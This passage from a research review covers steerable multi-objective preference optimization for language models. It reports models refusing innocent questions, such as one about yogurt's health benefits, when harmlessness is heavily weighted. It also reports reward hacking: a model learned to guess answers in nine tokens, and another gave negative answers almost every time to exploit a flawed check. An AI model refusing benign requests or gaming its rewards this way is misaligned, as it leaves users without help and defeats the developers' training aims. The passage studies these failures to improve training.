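A month later, Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, returned to mixing parameters. Their method, LambdaMix, gives a frozen model one adapter (a small set of extra parameters) per objective and adds the adapters together in proportion to the user's weights. This is much like a rewarded soup, except that the adapters train together. For each weighting drawn in training, the mixed model generates responses, and the same weights determine how much each reward counts.

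On Qwen3.5-9B, moving the weights from one extreme to the other changed LambdaMix's helpfulness score by 1.93 and its harmlessness score by 1.98. The most responsive of the four other preference-conditioned methods, a model that read the weights in its prompt, changed by only 0.30 and 0.38. On Qwen3.6-27B, using maths problems with formatting instructions, raising the weight on correctness steadily raised accuracy from 47 to 95 percent, while compliance with the instructions fell from 98 to 75 percent. Olmo 3 7B was the only model on which another method, which routes between separately trained adapters, had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix.

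These experiments also confirm that hypervolume is a poor measure of control. When Karouzos and Aletras varied the adapter mixture but always weighted the rewards equally in training, the range of helpfulness scores shrank by 94 percent, while hypervolume fell by only 7 percent.

The weak results for prompts may not contradict MAESTRO's success, because Karouzos and Aletras did not test MAESTRO and used newer models and a different training algorithm. It is unclear whether an adversary would have made their prompt-reading model more responsive.

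### When high scores stop meaning good answers

The set-max rule also works for language models, once developers have measured each model's average scores. But these scores come from reward models, which only estimate what people want.

A reward model that is accurate on average can still be a bad training target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training concentrates on responses whose scores are too high, which turns small average errors into large losses. The review lists the question of when such training is safe among the field's most important open problems. Because of these errors, a set of policies that includes the best one for every weighting of the reward models may still contain no good policy for some users.

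Lee and colleagues found an example in one of their own reward models. When harmlessness had a high weight, models trained by every method refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals high, while another not used in training scored them low. MAESTRO still scored highest under the new reward models, but Rewards-in-Context fell far behind.

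Some developers train several reward models for the same goal. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that maximise the models' average score or their lowest score. Maximising the lowest score is the maximin approach, with each reward model as a candidate for the true reward. This helps when at least one model gives a bad response a low score, but the models can share the same errors, and then the true reward is not among the candidates. Rewards for different goals can also help. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training an image generator on several rewards made reward exploitation start later and become less severe, but shortcuts could still dominate with long enough training.

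Combining rewards can also cause failures when each one measures what it should. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to solve maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and an equal one for using fewer than 200 tokens. The model learned to guess in nine tokens. It solved 22 percent of problems within four attempts, compared with 63 percent when it was rewarded only for correctness. Such a model can be Pareto-optimal, since hardly any response could be shorter.

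With equal weights, the result partly reflects the reward the designers chose, because a certain point for brevity can be worth more than an uncertain one for correctness. That doesn't explain another of their experiments, in which they trained Qwen3-1.7B with a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on a deliberately flawed check that accepted any negative answer. The model learned to give negative answers almost every time and was right on only 2 to 3 percent of attempts, which scores about 0.12 on the weighted sum it was trained to maximise. A model trained on correctness alone was right 31 percent of the time, which scores about 0.28 on the same sum.

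The cause is the training algorithm, which compares several responses to each prompt and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. Suppose none of eight responses is correct, and four are negative. The negative ones get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. Rescaling turns these rewards into +1 and −1, however small the weight on negative answers is. Hard problems therefore train the model towards negative answers as strongly as they would if the weight were large. Optimistic linear support would lose its guarantee with this solver, which returned a policy worth less than half as much as another available one.

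Li, Woo and colleagues propose counting the extra reward only when the answer is correct. A short correct answer then receives a reward of 1, a long correct answer 0.5 and a wrong answer 0. This is a nonlinear utility applied to each response separately, as under ESR, but it needs no running total. Trained with this rule, Qwen3-4B solved 58 percent of problems within four attempts, and its responses were 44 percent shorter than when it was trained on correctness alone. The rule requires one goal to come first, so it doesn't suit developers who want users to choose their own balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.
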